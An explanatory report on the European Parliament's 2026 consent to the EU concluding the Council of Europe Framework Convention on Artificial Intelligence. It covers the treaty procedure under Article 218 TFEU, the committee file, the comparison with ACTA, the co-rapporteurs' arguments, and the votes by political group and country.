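# The European Parliament's Consent to the Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence

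## The committee vote, the treaty and the bodies involved

On 27 January 2026 two European Parliament committees recommended that the European Union join an international treaty on how artificial intelligence (AI) affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention). The committees on civil liberties, justice and home affairs (LIBE) and on the internal market and consumer protection (IMCO) voted jointly, 77 to 19 with 8 abstentions. The full Parliament consented on 11 March, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions. On 21 April the Council of the EU, where the member states' ministers decide, adopted the decision that commits the EU to the treaty. The EU ratified it on 15 May in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). In October 2026 the Convention was still not in force because too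 few other signatories had ratified it.

In the operative part of the committees' text, the European Parliament's *Recommendation on the draft Council decision on the conclusion* (2026), Parliament consents to the conclusion of the Convention and instructs its President to inform the other institutions, the member states and the Secretary General of the Council of Europe. José Cepeda, a Spanish Social Democrat, and Paulo Cunha, a Portuguese member of the centre-right European People's Party, prepared the file as co-rapporteurs and set out their reasons in a longer explanatory statement.

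### The Convention and the AI Act

The Convention is the first legally binding international treaty devoted to AI. Under Article 1, activities throughout the life of an AI system are to be "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law" (Council of Europe, 2024). The treaty defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The treaty's 36 articles are addressed to governments. Each party must adopt or keep laws or other measures that put a set of common principles into effect, and must scale those measures to the severity and likelihood of the harm. The obligations are stricter for public authorities than for private companies, and a party need not apply them to activities that protect its national security. The Convention is a "framework" convention, so later instruments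 may supplement it on particular issues. The Council of Europe's treaty page lists twenty signatories, the EU and nineteen states. The states include the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Japan, but no EU member state.

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Convention binds governments, whereas the Act mostly binds providers, who supply AI systems, and deployers, who use them, directly and without the need for national laws. Both groups include public bodies as well as companies. The Act regulates how they place AI systems on the EU market, put them into service and use them. Their duties increase with the risk, and the Act prohibits certain practices outright. For high-risk systems, it sets requirements on data governance, technical documentation, human oversight, robustness, cybersecurity and monitoring after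 sale. Its transparency rules require that people be informed when they are dealing with an AI system and be able to identify AI-generated content. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion* (2025); the co-rapporteurs' explanatory statement incorrectly gives 2 August. The EU has chosen the Act as the main instrument for carrying out the Convention. Article 3 of the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) allows the Convention to be carried out only through the AI Act and other relevant EU law.

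### Institutions with similar names

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. It was founded in 1949, is based in Strasbourg, and is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights and the court that oversees it. All 27 EU member states belong to it, as do 19 other countries, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Ukraine. The EU is not a member, but Article 30 of the AI Convention expressly allows it to sign. Member governments act through the Committee of Ministers. The foreign ministers of the 46 states adopted the Convention at their annual meeting in Strasbourg on 17 May 2024, Agence Europe reported.

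The Council of the EU and the European Parliament are the EU's two lawmaking institutions. The Council consists of one national minister per member state, and which minister attends depends on the subject (Eurostat, 2021). EU documents usually call it "the Council". It is also commonly called the "Council of Ministers", which is easy to confuse with the Committee of Ministers in Strasbourg. The Council of the EU took both of the EU's formal decisions on the Convention, to sign it and to conclude it.

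The European Council is a separate EU institution in which the member states' heads of state or government meet regularly. It sets the Union's general political direction but cannot pass laws, according to *European Election Countdown*, a guide from TermCoord, the European Parliament's terminology unit. It has no formal role in the procedure by which the EU joined the Convention. The European Commission, the EU's executive, negotiated the text on the EU's behalf and later proposed that the EU conclude it.

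There are also two parliamentary bodies, the European Parliament and the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly. Voters in the 27 EU countries elect the European Parliament directly, and the EU could not have concluded the Convention without its consent. The Assembly's 306 members sit in the national parliaments of the 46 member states, which appoint them, according to a Council of Europe page meant to prevent confusion between the two bodies. The Assembly had no say in whether the EU joined the Convention, but it debates and adopts resolutions, some of them on AI. In one dated 2 October 2026, listed in the news section of the Council of Europe's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* page, an enlarged sitting of the Assembly called for the protection of workers as AI spreads. Both bodies meet in Strasbourg, so a news report of a vote there on AI may concern either of them.

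### From signature to entry into force

In international law, a signatory becomes a party to a treaty of this kind after it signs and ratifies the treaty and the treaty enters into force. Between the EU's signature and ratification, the Parliament must give its consent and the Council must adopt a decision to conclude the treaty. Most of the confusion about the events of 2026 comes from mixing up these internal EU steps with the international ones.

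Signing a treaty expresses an intention to become a party. It does not bind the signatory to the treaty's terms, but according to the Council of Europe's glossary of treaty terms, a signatory must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose unless it has made clear that it will not join. The EU signed the Convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature in Vilnius, subject to later conclusion. Parliament did not need to approve the signature. When the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, reported the signature, it listed a Commission proposal and Parliament's consent as the remaining steps.

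Under the consent procedure, the Parliament can approve or reject a proposal but cannot amend it. Members voted on the Council of the European Union's draft *Council Decision on the conclusion, on behalf of the European Union*, dated 22 July 2025. They could not change the Convention either, because the text of a Council of Europe treaty is final once the Committee of Ministers has adopted it.

Conclusion is the EU's internal decision to be bound by a treaty. The Council adopted this decision in Luxembourg on 21 April 2026. It has four articles and approves the Convention together with two declarations, one on private companies and one on the territory where the treaty will apply. Its fourth article put it into force the day it was adopted, so the EU's legal database marks it "In force". That label applies only to the Council's decision and does not show whether the Convention itself is in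 force.

Ratification is the external step that corresponds to conclusion. The signatory gives its definitive agreement to be bound by depositing a formal instrument with the treaty's depositary, here the Secretary General of the Council of Europe. The EU deposited its instrument on 15 May 2026, during the 135th session of the Committee of Ministers. The Convention also allows "acceptance" and "approval", which the Council of Europe's glossary covers in the same entry as ratification.

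Entry into force also depends on other signatories. The Convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's counts as one of the five. A waiting period of at least three months follows the fifth ratification. The EU becomes a party in the strict sense only then, because the glossary defines parties as states and organisations "for which the treaty is in force", though the Council of Europe's own page about the Convention already lists the EU under "Parties".

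The European Parliament's press release on the day of the vote, *Parliament backs EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), confused signature with conclusion. It said that members had consented to "the EU's signature" of the treaty, but the EU had signed eighteen months earlier, and the same release lists it among the existing signatories. The title of the resolution that members adopted, the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026), refers to a draft decision on "the conclusion" of the Convention, and the Council of Europe (2026) used the same word in its notice of the vote. The error makes the vote look like an early step, although only the Council's decision and the deposit of the instrument remained on the EU's side.

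### Timeline

Work on the Convention and the AI Act ran in parallel, and the two were adopted within a month of each other. The Commission dates the drafting of the Convention from June 2022, while the Parliament, in its press release, dates the negotiations from that September.

- **2019:** The Council of Europe gives an ad hoc committee, CAHAI, the task of examining whether a treaty on AI is feasible.
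- **2022:** A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence, CAI, takes over and begins to draft and negotiate the text. On 18 August the Commission asks the Council of the EU for authority to negotiate on the EU's behalf.
- **March 2024:** CAI finishes its draft.
- **17 May 2024:** The Committee of Ministers adopts the Convention.
- **13 June 2024:** The European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopt the AI Act, which enters into force on 1 August.
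- **28 August 2024:** The Council of the EU authorises signature.
- **5 September 2024:** The Convention opens for signature in Vilnius. The EU signs, as do ten states, including the United Kingdom, the United States and Israel.
- **3 June 2025:** The Commission proposes that the EU conclude the Convention.
- **29 July 2025:** The Council of the EU requests the Parliament's consent.
- **27 January 2026:** LIBE and IMCO recommend consent.
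- **11 March 2026:** The full Parliament consents.
- **21 April 2026:** The Council of the EU adopts the decision on conclusion, which appears in the Official Journal on 13 May.
- **15 May 2026:** The EU ratifies the Convention.

The EU took a little over twenty months to ratify the convention after signing it. Nearly nine months passed before the Commission made its proposal. The Parliament had the file for a little over seven months, and the Council adopted its decision within six weeks of the Parliament's vote.

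## How the European Parliament gives or refuses consent to a treaty

The EU joins international agreements under Article 218 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020), or TFEU, one of the EU's two founding treaties. The Council of the EU makes the formal decisions to open negotiations, sign the agreement and conclude it. Parliament votes only once, shortly before the Council concludes the agreement, but many agreements require its consent.

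### The steps of Article 218

The procedure begins with a recommendation to the Council, normally from the Commission, to open negotiations. If the Council agrees, it names a negotiator. It may also give the negotiator directives and appoint a special committee that the negotiator must consult. The European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022) reached the Council on 18 August 2022, and the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* (2022) authorised the talks on 21 November.

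Once the text is agreed, the negotiator proposes signature and the Council authorises it. The Council can also decide then to apply the agreement provisionally, before it enters into force. Parliament has no vote on either decision, but under paragraph 10 the other institutions must keep it "immediately and fully informed" at every stage.

The negotiator then proposes that the EU conclude the agreement, as the Commission did for the Convention on 3 June 2025. The Council drafts the decision it intends to adopt and sends it to Parliament with a request for consent. For the Convention, the member states' ambassadors to the EU chose on 23 July to decide on the request in writing. The Council's secretariat gave governments until noon on 28 July to answer yes or no (Council of the European Union, *Written procedure to approve the decision to request the consent*, 2025). The request went to Parliament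 the next day.

If Parliament consents, the Council can adopt the decision, normally by qualified majority, which means at least 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Some agreements require unanimity, including association agreements and the EU's planned accession to the European Convention on Human Rights. That accession would also need the approval of every member state under its own constitution. The decision to join the AI Convention, also a Council of Europe treaty, required only a qualified majority, so no single government could have blocked it.

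### Why Parliament's consent was compulsory

Article 218(6) separates agreements that need Parliament's consent from those on which the Council merely consults it. When it only consults, the Council may set a deadline and go ahead if Parliament has not given an opinion by then. The Council needs consent for five kinds of agreement:

- association agreements;
- accession to the European Convention on Human Rights;
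- agreements that set up a specific institutional framework by organising cooperation procedures;
- agreements with important budgetary implications;
- agreements in fields where the ordinary legislative procedure applies, or a special procedure that itself requires Parliament's consent.

The Council relied on the last of these, point (6)(a)(v), for the Convention. In the ordinary legislative procedure, Parliament and the Council jointly adopt a law proposed by the Commission. They adopted the AI Act this way, and Article 114 TFEU, on which the Council based its decision to join the Convention, prescribes the same procedure. The Council therefore had to obtain Parliament's consent. Without point (v), the Council could commit the EU by treaty to rules that it could not enact as legislation without Parliament.

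Parliament has had this power since the Lisbon Treaty took effect in December 2009. Under the older rules, according to the scholarly article *Navigating Art. 218 TFEU*, the Council needed Parliament's assent only when it intended to amend a law that the two had adopted jointly. The Commission considers the Convention fully consistent with the AI Act and did not propose changing the Act to join, so the older rules would probably not have given Parliament a veto.

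### Why the decision rests on Article 114

A Council decision on a treaty needs a procedural legal basis, here Article 218(6)(a)(v), and a substantive one, the article that gives the EU power over the subject. The Council chose Article 114, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws to support the internal market. This is a surprising basis for a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is also narrower than the basis of the AI Act, which rests on both Article 114 and Article 16, which allows the EU to make rules on personal data. The Council mentions both articles in the third recital of its draft decision.

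The Commission defended the choice with a test from the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. A measure with a main purpose and an incidental one must rest on the single article that the main purpose requires. A measure needs several articles only in the exceptional case where its purposes are inextricably linked and none is incidental. The Commission found that the Convention and the AI Act had aligned scope and objectives and largely overlapping obligations. It concluded that the right basis was Article 114, "the primary legal basis of the AI Act".

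The Commission's reasoning is incomplete because it does not discuss Article 16 or explain why the Act needs that article and the Convention does not. The likely reason is that data protection plays a small part in both. In the Act, Article 16 supports only certain rules on police use of AI, such as the limits on remote biometric identification. In the Convention, privacy and data protection form one principle among several. If data protection is incidental to the treaty, the test leaves Article 114 as the only legal basis. Human rights could not be a separate basis because the EU has no general power to legislate on them.

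The choice of legal basis made no practical difference to Parliament. Article 16 also prescribes the ordinary legislative procedure, so the Council would have needed Parliament's consent and a qualified majority either way. The choice might have mattered more to Denmark and Ireland, whose special arrangements with the EU exempt them from some of the Act's rules based on Article 16.

The question had arisen well before the file reached Parliament. The Council of the European Union had already used Article 114 alone for the negotiating mandate in 2022, when the AI Act was still a proposal, and it did so again in its *Council Decision on the signing, on behalf of the European Union* (2024).

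### The file in Parliament

Parliament handled the request as file 2025/0136(NLE), where NLE stands for a non-legislative procedure. The LIBE and IMCO committees, which had also dealt jointly with the AI Act, shared responsibility for it under Rule 59 of Parliament's rules of procedure. *The European Parliament's new Rules of Procedure* (Mańko, 2024) describes how this joint committee procedure has worked since a reform in July 2024. The procedure is available when a matter falls within the competence of two or three committees and none has a stronger claim than the others. The committees meet and vote together. Their chairs take turns presiding unless they agree otherwise, and each committee appoints one rapporteur, the member who prepares the file.

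The committees count as a single committee for quorums and majorities. The 77 votes in favour in January 2026 were therefore a majority of the combined body, and neither LIBE nor IMCO could have blocked the recommendation in a separate vote.

José Cepeda and Paulo Cunha became co-rapporteurs on 12 September 2025. Parliament announced the referral in plenary on 6 October and named four other committees that could give opinions. Three of them declined, according to the procedure table in the Parliament's recommendation: the budget committee on 30 June, the legal affairs committee on 15 July, and the industry, research and energy committee on 23 September. The first two decided before the Council had sent its request, presumably based on the Commission's proposal.

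Each of the three committees that gave no opinion had some reason to take an interest. Because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, it will have to pay a separate contribution to the Conference of the Parties, the body that will follow the treaty's application, and the Commission's proposal gave no amount. The legal affairs committee could have examined the choice of Article 114 as the legal basis, and the industry committee could have considered the effect on companies and research. Without their opinions, the file sent to the plenary had no separate committee assessment of cost, legal basis or industrial effects.

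The committee on culture and education decided on 24 September to send a letter instead of a full opinion. It adopted the text on 2 December and sent it two days later, signed by its chair, Nela Riehl. In the letter, the committee supported concluding the convention, mainly out of concern for creators' rights and cultural diversity.

LIBE and IMCO worked at an ordinary pace, voting on their report on 27 January 2026 and tabling it on 2 February. Parliament's rules give the responsible committee six months from referral to adopt its recommendation. The vote came two days before that deadline even if the six months are counted from the Council's request instead. After the deadline, the Conference of Presidents, made up of Parliament's President and the leaders of the political groups, may put the matter on the plenary agenda itself or extend the period.

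### What Parliament could and could not do

The European Parliament decides on a request for consent in a single vote, without amendments. In the July 2025 edition of its rules of procedure, Rule 107 covers the consent procedure and Rule 117 covers international agreements (European Parliament, 2025). They correspond to Rules 105 and 114 in the May 2023 edition (European Parliament, 2023). The vote of 11 March also covered the two declarations attached to the Council's draft decision, so a member who supported the treaty but objected to one of the declarations had to accept or reject everything, or abstain.

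The committees had hardly more freedom. They had to recommend approval or rejection, and the only admissible amendment in committee was one that reversed the rapporteurs' recommendation. The text could cite the documents it relied on but could not include recitals, the numbered paragraphs in which EU acts usually give their reasons. The Parliament's resolution of 11 March therefore consists of citations and two short operative paragraphs.

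Consent requires a majority of the votes cast unless the EU treaties specify another majority, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *EP Rules of Procedure* (2014). Abstentions do not count as votes cast. The Convention needed 279 of the 556 votes cast on 11 March and received 455.

If the vote had failed, the Council's draft would have counted as rejected, and Parliament's President would have had to inform the Council that the EU could not conclude the agreement. The Council cannot override a refusal. The EU would have remained a signatory without becoming a party. The AI Act would have continued to apply unchanged, because its legal force does not depend on the Convention. The other signatories could still have ratified the Convention. Article 218 does not prevent the Council from asking for consent again later, with the same text or a renegotiated one.

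Parliament's influence over the content of a treaty has to come earlier or by other routes. The 2023 rules offer several:

- **Before negotiations:** Parliament may ask the Council not to authorise talks until it has stated its position on the proposed mandate.
- **Before conclusion:** it may adopt recommendations to the Council and the Commission, and the responsible committee may present an interim report that proposes changes to the agreement or to the way the EU carries it out.
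- **Alongside the vote:** the committee may table a separate resolution with reasons and recommendations for implementation.
- **Instead of an immediate vote:** Parliament may postpone its decision for up to a year on the committee's recommendation.
- **Through the Court of Justice:** the committee or a tenth of all members may propose that Parliament ask whether the agreement is compatible with the EU treaties. If Parliament agrees, the vote on consent waits for the Court's opinion. An adverse opinion blocks the agreement unless the negotiators amend it or the member states revise the EU treaties.

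The resolution of 11 March cites no interim report or accompanying resolution, so Parliament attached no conditions or recommendations of its own to its consent, though the rules allowed it to set out in a separate text how it wanted the EU to apply the Convention. Such recommendations would not have bound the Council or the Commission, but they would have recorded the position of a majority of Parliament, which the co-rapporteurs' explanatory statement does not do.

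That statement has no legal force. Under the rules, it is the sole responsibility of the rapporteurs, and neither the committees nor the plenary vote on it. A member who voted for consent did not by that vote endorse the co-rapporteurs' views on deepfakes, children or human oversight. The statement can give the opposite impression because its argument ends with "This Parliament firmly supports that path", although Parliament never voted on those words. It is good evidence of what Cepeda and Cunha thought the treaty was for, but nobody can rely on it as Parliament's interpretation of the Convention.

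### The refusal of the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement

Parliament has used this veto against a treaty that the EU had already signed. The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) was meant to set common standards for enforcing intellectual property rights, including on the internet. The EU negotiated it with the United States, Japan and eight other countries, and signed it in Tokyo in January 2012. On 4 July 2012 Parliament refused consent by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions. ACTA was the first trade agreement that Parliament rejected under its Lisbon Treaty powers.

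The vote ended the EU's participation. The Commission had asked the Court of Justice that spring whether ACTA was compatible with fundamental rights, and some centre-right members wanted to postpone the vote until the Court replied. The majority declined to wait, and the Commission withdrew its question in December. ACTA needed six ratifications to enter into force, but only Japan ratified it.

Parliament decided on ACTA by a single vote under Article 218(6), as in 2026, but ACTA was a trade agreement, and trade agreements also follow Article 207 TFEU (Kreilinger, 2018). Twenty-two member states signed ACTA alongside the EU because it contained provisions on criminal enforcement, and it would also have needed national ratification. The EU signed the AI Convention without its member states, on the ground that it has exclusive competence, meaning the sole power to conclude the treaty.

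The cases of ACTA and the AI Convention differed more in their politics than in law. In early 2012, tens of thousands of people demonstrated against ACTA in European cities, many because they feared it would lead internet providers to monitor their customers. All five parliamentary committees that examined ACTA opposed consent. Every committee that took a position on the AI Convention was in favour, and the members most concerned with fundamental rights, who had led the opposition to ACTA, mostly supported the treaty.

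Both times, the Commission gave Parliament a similar assurance that EU law already met the treaty's standards and would not have to change. This did not persuade a majority in 2012, because many members objected to the standards themselves and to their vague wording.

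## What the committees recommended and how members voted

José Cepeda and Paulo Cunha recommended that the EU join the Convention, although they considered it less demanding than existing EU law. In their explanatory statement to the European Parliament's *Recommendation on the draft Council decision* (2026), they called it "an international baseline" and wrote that the AI Act and other EU laws already "set a higher, more detailed level of protection". Much of their case therefore concerned the treaty's effect outside the EU. They also expected the treaty to strengthen the standing of the EU's own rules, and they linked it to elections, deepfakes, children and public trust in AI.

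### The co-rapporteurs' case

Cepeda and Cunha cite Article 22 of the Convention, which lets a party protect people more widely than the treaty requires, so the EU could join without lowering its standards. They list the EU laws that they expect to give effect to the treaty: the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the laws against discrimination, and rules on product safety, product liability and political advertising. They assert that these laws go further than the treaty but do not compare them with it article by article. Szczepanski (2026), in *Council of Europe AI Convention*, drew the same conclusion from the committee vote. In her account, the treaty lets the EU promote a global framework without reopening the AI Act, despite the difficulties in applying the Act.

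If EU law already goes further than the convention, the EU needs another reason to join, and the first one the co-rapporteurs give is legitimacy. They say joining would "anchor" the AI Act in a binding framework that other countries recognise. They seem to mean that a rule is harder to dismiss as peculiar to Europe when governments elsewhere have accepted its principles as human rights obligations. The treaty's binding minimum might also keep the EU from weakening the AI Act later, though Cepeda and Cunha do not argue this.

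Their second reason is that they want the other signatories to "globalise this standard" and align themselves with the EU's approach. The phrase follows a passage on human oversight, which says that people must be able to supervise high-risk systems in use, with suitable interface tools, and mentions the risks of agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. They acknowledge that the Convention does not explicitly require such oversight, and they offer the AI Act as an example of how to provide it. So on this point they hope that other countries will copy EU law voluntarily, because the treaty will not oblige them to.

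Cepeda and Cunha begin their discussion of elections with the use of generative AI to spread manipulative content on a large scale. They consider the treaty's transparency requirements "key" to dealing with malicious deepfakes, which they see as a danger to individual dignity, public trust and democratic stability. They write that the Convention provides an international basis for demanding transparency, traceability and accountability from those who develop or deploy systems that can influence public debate. Because the treaty addresses governments, these demands would apply to a company only through the laws or other measures of a party to the treaty.

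They extend the argument to broader dangers, including automated cyberattacks, attacks on critical infrastructure, hybrid threats (hostile acts short of open war) and concentrations of technological power that they consider incompatible with an open society. They write that the Convention recognises the need for measures against "these risks". That reading is generous, because parties need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security.

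The passage on children deals with conversational systems and AI applications aimed at minors. Cepeda and Cunha describe children as psychologically, cognitively and emotionally vulnerable, and cite the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child and a 2021 comment by the UN committee that monitors it. They want "the implementation of the Convention in the Union" to prevent manipulative design, undue influence and unsafe interactions. This leaves the detailed protection to EU law.

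Two later texts present the co-rapporteurs' views as Parliament's, although Parliament never adopted them. The European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the plenary vote in its legislative database, repeats most of the passage almost word for word without mentioning the co-rapporteurs. *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the news site European Interest, describes the vision of AI in the statement's closing lines as "a path that Parliament fully endorses".

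The co-rapporteurs link rights to the economy by arguing that people will accept AI, and companies will be able to introduce it, only if the public trusts it. They add that systems designed with full respect for fundamental rights, including data protection, will be of higher quality and more reliable. They insist that developers need a legal basis under data protection law for any personal data they use to build or run AI systems. The statement cites no evidence for its claims about public acceptance and quality, though both could be tested.

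Cepeda and Cunha also present the treaty as good for innovation, which may have made it easier for two rapporteurs from rival groups to agree on a text and for the centre-right to support it. Cepeda and Cunha do not estimate the costs to companies or public authorities, or discuss any argument against joining.

In a March 2026 interview, Cunha called the treaty a kind of "constitution" for AI and said he expected the United States, which had signed but not ratified it, to join. The comparison has some legal basis, because agreements the EU has concluded rank above ordinary EU legislation once they are in force. But the EU will carry out the Convention only through the AI Act and other EU law, so these lower-ranking laws determine what it means for people in the EU.

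His expectation about the United States matters more to the argument. EU law would have applied with or without the treaty, so by the co-rapporteurs' account the treaty's main practical benefit must come from countries whose laws protect people less, and only if those countries ratify it and then change what they do.

### The culture committee's argument about creators

The committee on culture and education supported the treaty out of concern for creators. In its letter to LIBE and IMCO, which Parliament published with the recommendation, the committee acknowledged that generative AI offers opportunities but warned that the technology may reduce the incentive to create original work and threaten creators' livelihoods. It also objected to the use of protected works without permission, transparency or payment.

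The committee then connected these concerns to the Convention's general principles:

- **Legality and accountability:** Creators must keep full control over their works, including the right to authorise or prohibit their use in training generative AI.
- **Equality and non-discrimination:** The duty to prevent biased outcomes may help to protect cultural and linguistic diversity from harmful algorithms.
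- **Transparency and oversight:** The use of creative works in AI systems must be lawful and identifiable, and people must be able to find original works and trace AI-generated content.
- **Participation and education:** The treaty's provisions on public awareness fit with EU programmes for AI literacy and media literacy.

The first of these steps is the weakest. The Convention has no article on copyright, and a general duty of accountability does not give authors the right to refuse the use of their books as training data. That right has to come from copyright law. The committee first writes that the principles "could help create conditions" in which works are better protected, but a few lines later it states that creators "must retain full control". The letter is better evidence of what the committee wanted from AI policy than of what the treaty requires.

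Cepeda and Cunha did not take up the argument or mention creators or copyright in their statement. In the same session as the vote on the Convention, Parliament adopted a separate resolution on copyright and generative AI by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. Because that resolution covered creative works, members who cared mainly about creators did not have to rely on the treaty.

### Declared input from Apple and a Spanish industry association

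Under Parliament's rules, Cepeda and Cunha attached a declaration of the outside input they had included in their report. They listed two interest representatives, Apple and the Asociación Española de Economía Digital, a Spanish digital industry association. They listed no foreign governments or embassies.

The declaration does not describe the input, so readers cannot match it to particular sentences. It shows that two business interests contributed to the text, but does not indicate that either changed the recommendation. It names no human rights group, consumer organisation or creators' association. The co-rapporteurs may have heard from others, because the declaration covers only input they included, and they alone were responsible for drawing up the list.

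### The votes by political group

Parliament has eight political groups, and some members belong to none. The groups split almost the same way in committee and in plenary. The committee figures below come from the roll call in the committees' report, and the plenary figures come from *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page on HowTheyVote.eu, which compiles official voting data.

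| Group | Committees, 27 January (for / against / abstained) | Plenary, 11 March: for | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (EPP), centre-right | 31 / 1 / 0 | 164 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Socialists and Democrats (S&D), centre-left | 20 / 0 / 0 | 116 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Patriots for Europe, nationalist right | 0 / 11 / 1 | 0 | 56 | 7 | 21 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), national-conservative | 0 / 1 / 7 | 3 | 11 | 63 | 4 |
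| Renew Europe, liberal | 13 / 0 / 0 | 69 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 7 / 0 / 0 | 47 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| The Left | 6 / 0 / 0 | 42 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (ESN), far right | 0 / 5 / 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 3 |
| Non-attached members | 0 / 1 / 0 | 14 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| **Total** | **77 / 19 / 8** | **455** | **101** | **74** | **88** |

The committees' vote in January was close to the plenary result in March, with 74% of those voting in favour in committee and 72% in plenary. The share of abstentions changed most, rising from 8% to 12%.

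The EPP and S&D together supplied 280 votes in March, one more than the 279 needed, so the majority did not depend on any small group. If every member who abstained or stayed away had voted against, the result would still have been 455 votes to 263 in favour. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2026), which includes corrections that members submit in the two weeks after a session, shows none for this vote.

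Few members changed position between the two votes. Of the 19 who voted against in committee, 15 did so again in plenary and three did not vote. The other, Branko Grims, a Slovenian member of the EPP, opposed the recommendation in January but voted for consent in March. All seven ECR members who abstained in committee abstained again, as did Jaroslav Bžoch, a Czech member of the Patriots. Roberto Vannacci of Italy voted against both times, first as a member of the Patriots and then as a member of ESN.

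Cunha voted in favour on both occasions. Cepeda's name is missing from both lists, and neither list explains why.

Only one of the three ECR members who voted in favour, Waldemar Tomaszewski of Lithuania, came from the group's established delegations. The other two, Sander Smit and Jessika van Leeuwen of the Dutch farmers' party BBB, had belonged to the EPP until that week. According to EUmatrix's *Plenary Voting Analysis* of the March session, they left over climate policy and the EU's trade deal with the South American bloc Mercosur.

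Majorities like this are common in the current Parliament. EUmatrix calculated that the EPP and S&D had prevailed together against the Patriots in 56.6% of roll-call votes since the 2024 elections. It was less common for the EPP to vote unanimously. In the same session, its members split 78 to 79 over a call for more majority voting in EU enlargement talks, and the call passed by 301 votes to 300.

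Opposition came from the left as well as the right. The nine non-attached members who voted against included five from Smer, the Slovak party led by Robert Fico that used to sit with the Socialists and Democrats, and both members of the Communist Party of Greece. João Oliveira of Portugal was the only member of The Left to abstain.

### National differences

The treaty had more supporters than opponents in each of the ten national delegations for which HowTheyVote.eu shows totals, but the margins varied widely.

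| Country | For | Against | Abstained | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 41 | 4 | 2 | 87% |
| Germany | 76 | 13 | 1 | 84% |
| Sweden | 16 | 3 | 0 | 84% |
| Netherlands | 24 | 5 | 1 | 80% |
| Romania | 22 | 0 | 6 | 79% |
| Belgium | 16 | 3 | 2 | 76% |
| France | 36 | 21 | 1 | 62% |
| Italy | 39 | 9 | 22 | 56% |
| Poland | 24 | 6 | 19 | 49% |
| Czechia | 7 | 2 | 10 | 37% |

The size of particular parties explains most of the variation. All 22 Italian abstentions came from Brothers of Italy, the party of Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni, and all 19 Polish abstentions came from the ECR delegation led by Law and Justice, Poland's main opposition party. These two delegations account for 41 of ECR's 63 abstentions. Six of the ten Czech members who abstained belong to ANO, the party of Prime Minister Andrej Babiš. ANO sits with the Patriots and accounts for six of that group's seven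 abstentions.

France had the most votes against of the ten countries. Seventeen came from the Patriots, mostly from Marine Le Pen's National Rally, and four from ECR. Another 23 French members did not vote, more than a quarter of all non-voters. The 13 German votes against all came from Alternative for Germany, which provides about half of ESN's members. The three Swedish votes against came from the Sweden Democrats, who broke with the ECR majority.

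Five of the parties that withheld support led national governments at the time. Brothers of Italy, ANO and the Flemish party N-VA abstained, while Fidesz in Hungary and Smer in Slovakia voted against. Their votes in Parliament did not bind their ministers in the Council of the EU, and the five governments would have been too few to block the Council's decision to conclude the convention.

### The opponents' and abstainers' reasons

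The committees' report, the roll call and the press accounts of the votes contain no explanation from any of the 101 members who voted against or the 74 who abstained. The report includes the co-rapporteurs' statement and the culture committee's letter, both in favour, and no dissenting opinion. Members can also explain a vote in the chamber, in writing or on their party's website, so opponents may have given their reasons there. The arguments in these sources are therefore one-sided, and the quality of the majority's case is no guide to the quality of the case against it.

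The vote shows little about members' motives, because those who found the treaty too strict, too weak or unnecessary all had the same voting options. Even a member who accepted the co-rapporteurs' premise that EU law already goes further could have voted against the treaty, since they might have concluded that it added nothing. The available evidence does not link any of these positions to a particular group.

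These members do not seem to reject international agreements as such. Immediately after the vote on the Convention, Parliament consented to an agreement between the EU and Ecuador on cooperation with Europol, the EU's police agency. Every member of the Patriots, ECR and ESN who voted supported it, according to the European Parliament's roll call. Its rapporteur, Matthieu Valet of the Patriots, had voted against the Convention both in committee and in plenary.

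The other is that they see no problem with AI that calls for a public response. An amendment from the Patriots and ECR to the resolution on copyright and generative AI would have acknowledged that creative works "can effectively be copied and used illegally" by AI, while warning against harming the competitiveness of Europe's AI sector. EUmatrix reports that Parliament rejected it by 410 votes to 174, with the EPP siding with the centre and left. Most of the Patriots then abstained on the resolution as a whole, whereas most of them opposed the Convention. ECR split 33 to 25 on the copyright resolution, with 15 abstentions, but most of its members abstained on the Convention. Brothers of Italy voted for the copyright resolution and Law and Justice voted against it, so their abstentions on the Convention may not reflect a shared view of AI policy.

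A week later, ECR did publish its position on another AI file, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act and postpones the duties on high-risk systems. LIBE and IMCO voted on the changes on 18 March. In *ECR backs AI Omnibus but warns*, the group welcomed efforts to make the Act clearer and more workable but complained that the compromise fell short of what Europe needs to compete in AI. The statement explains why ECR supported amending the Act. The same priorities might well make the group hesitate over a further set of obligations, but it would be a guess to treat them as its reason for abstaining on the Convention.

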